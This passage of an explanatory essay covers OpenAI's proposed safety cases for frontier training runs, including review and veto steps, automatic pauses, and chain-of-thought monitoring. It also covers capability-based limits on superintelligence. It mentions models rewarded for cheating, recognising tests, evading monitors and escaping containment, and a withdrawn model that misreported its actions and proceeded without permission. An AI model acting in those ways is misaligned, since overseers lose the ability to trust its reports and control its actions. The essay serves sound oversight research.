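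OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

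OpenAI's documents cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, explains that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. Developers should repair tasks that reward cheating and track whether models recognise tests. They should also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automatic graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade the people and programs monitoring that reasoning. Relaxed adversarial training, by contrast, trains the model on the inspectors' verdict. Hubinger wanted that training pressure because he expected transparency to be hard to obtain, while OpenAI is protecting a source of evidence it already has, the model's reasoning.

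Approval involves several people. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, OpenAI pauses all the runs it affects.

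The reviewers are approving a training procedure before anyone has seen the model it will produce. They can still check some parts of the case, such as whether an unanswered alert stops the run, because those parts don't depend on which strategies the run finds. But when the training team says that its data won't teach deception, or that its monitors would notice deception, it is making a prediction about strategies that don't exist yet. Even containment depends on the model, because a more capable one may find a gap that earlier ones missed.

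OpenAI narrows the uncertainty in two ways. It uses intermediate versions of models in training to attack the barriers meant to contain them, much as Hubinger would use earlier versions to inspect later ones. In August, it also kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the safeguards. Small runs provide good evidence about faults that already appear at that scale, but little about those that emerge only with greater capability.

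In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan tie safety cases to deployment in a given context. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* likewise concerns an agent working in a known setting. During a training run, the system is unfinished and its use is often undecided, so reviewers can reasonably approve only a limited stretch of training before reviewing it again.

By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before each model moved from research to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI had already held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Citing press reports, thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* says the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and continued tasks without asking permission. Reviewers could test Astra because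 it existed, but a training run has to be approved before there is a model to test.

On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a broader proposal from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Each time a company's models were about to pass a set level of capability, the company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. At the first level, the criteria would focus on how well people can monitor the models, a task OpenAI says becomes harder as models improve. The levels would depend partly on how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that measures of text prediction are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning.

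Altman and Brockman also want shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, which could rise as confidence in safety methods grows. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it went far beyond what people can understand. In the toy model of X and Y, such limits would slow training until the overseer's understanding could keep pace. They would also hold back the permissive developer, so a cautious developer would no longer fall behind. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced.
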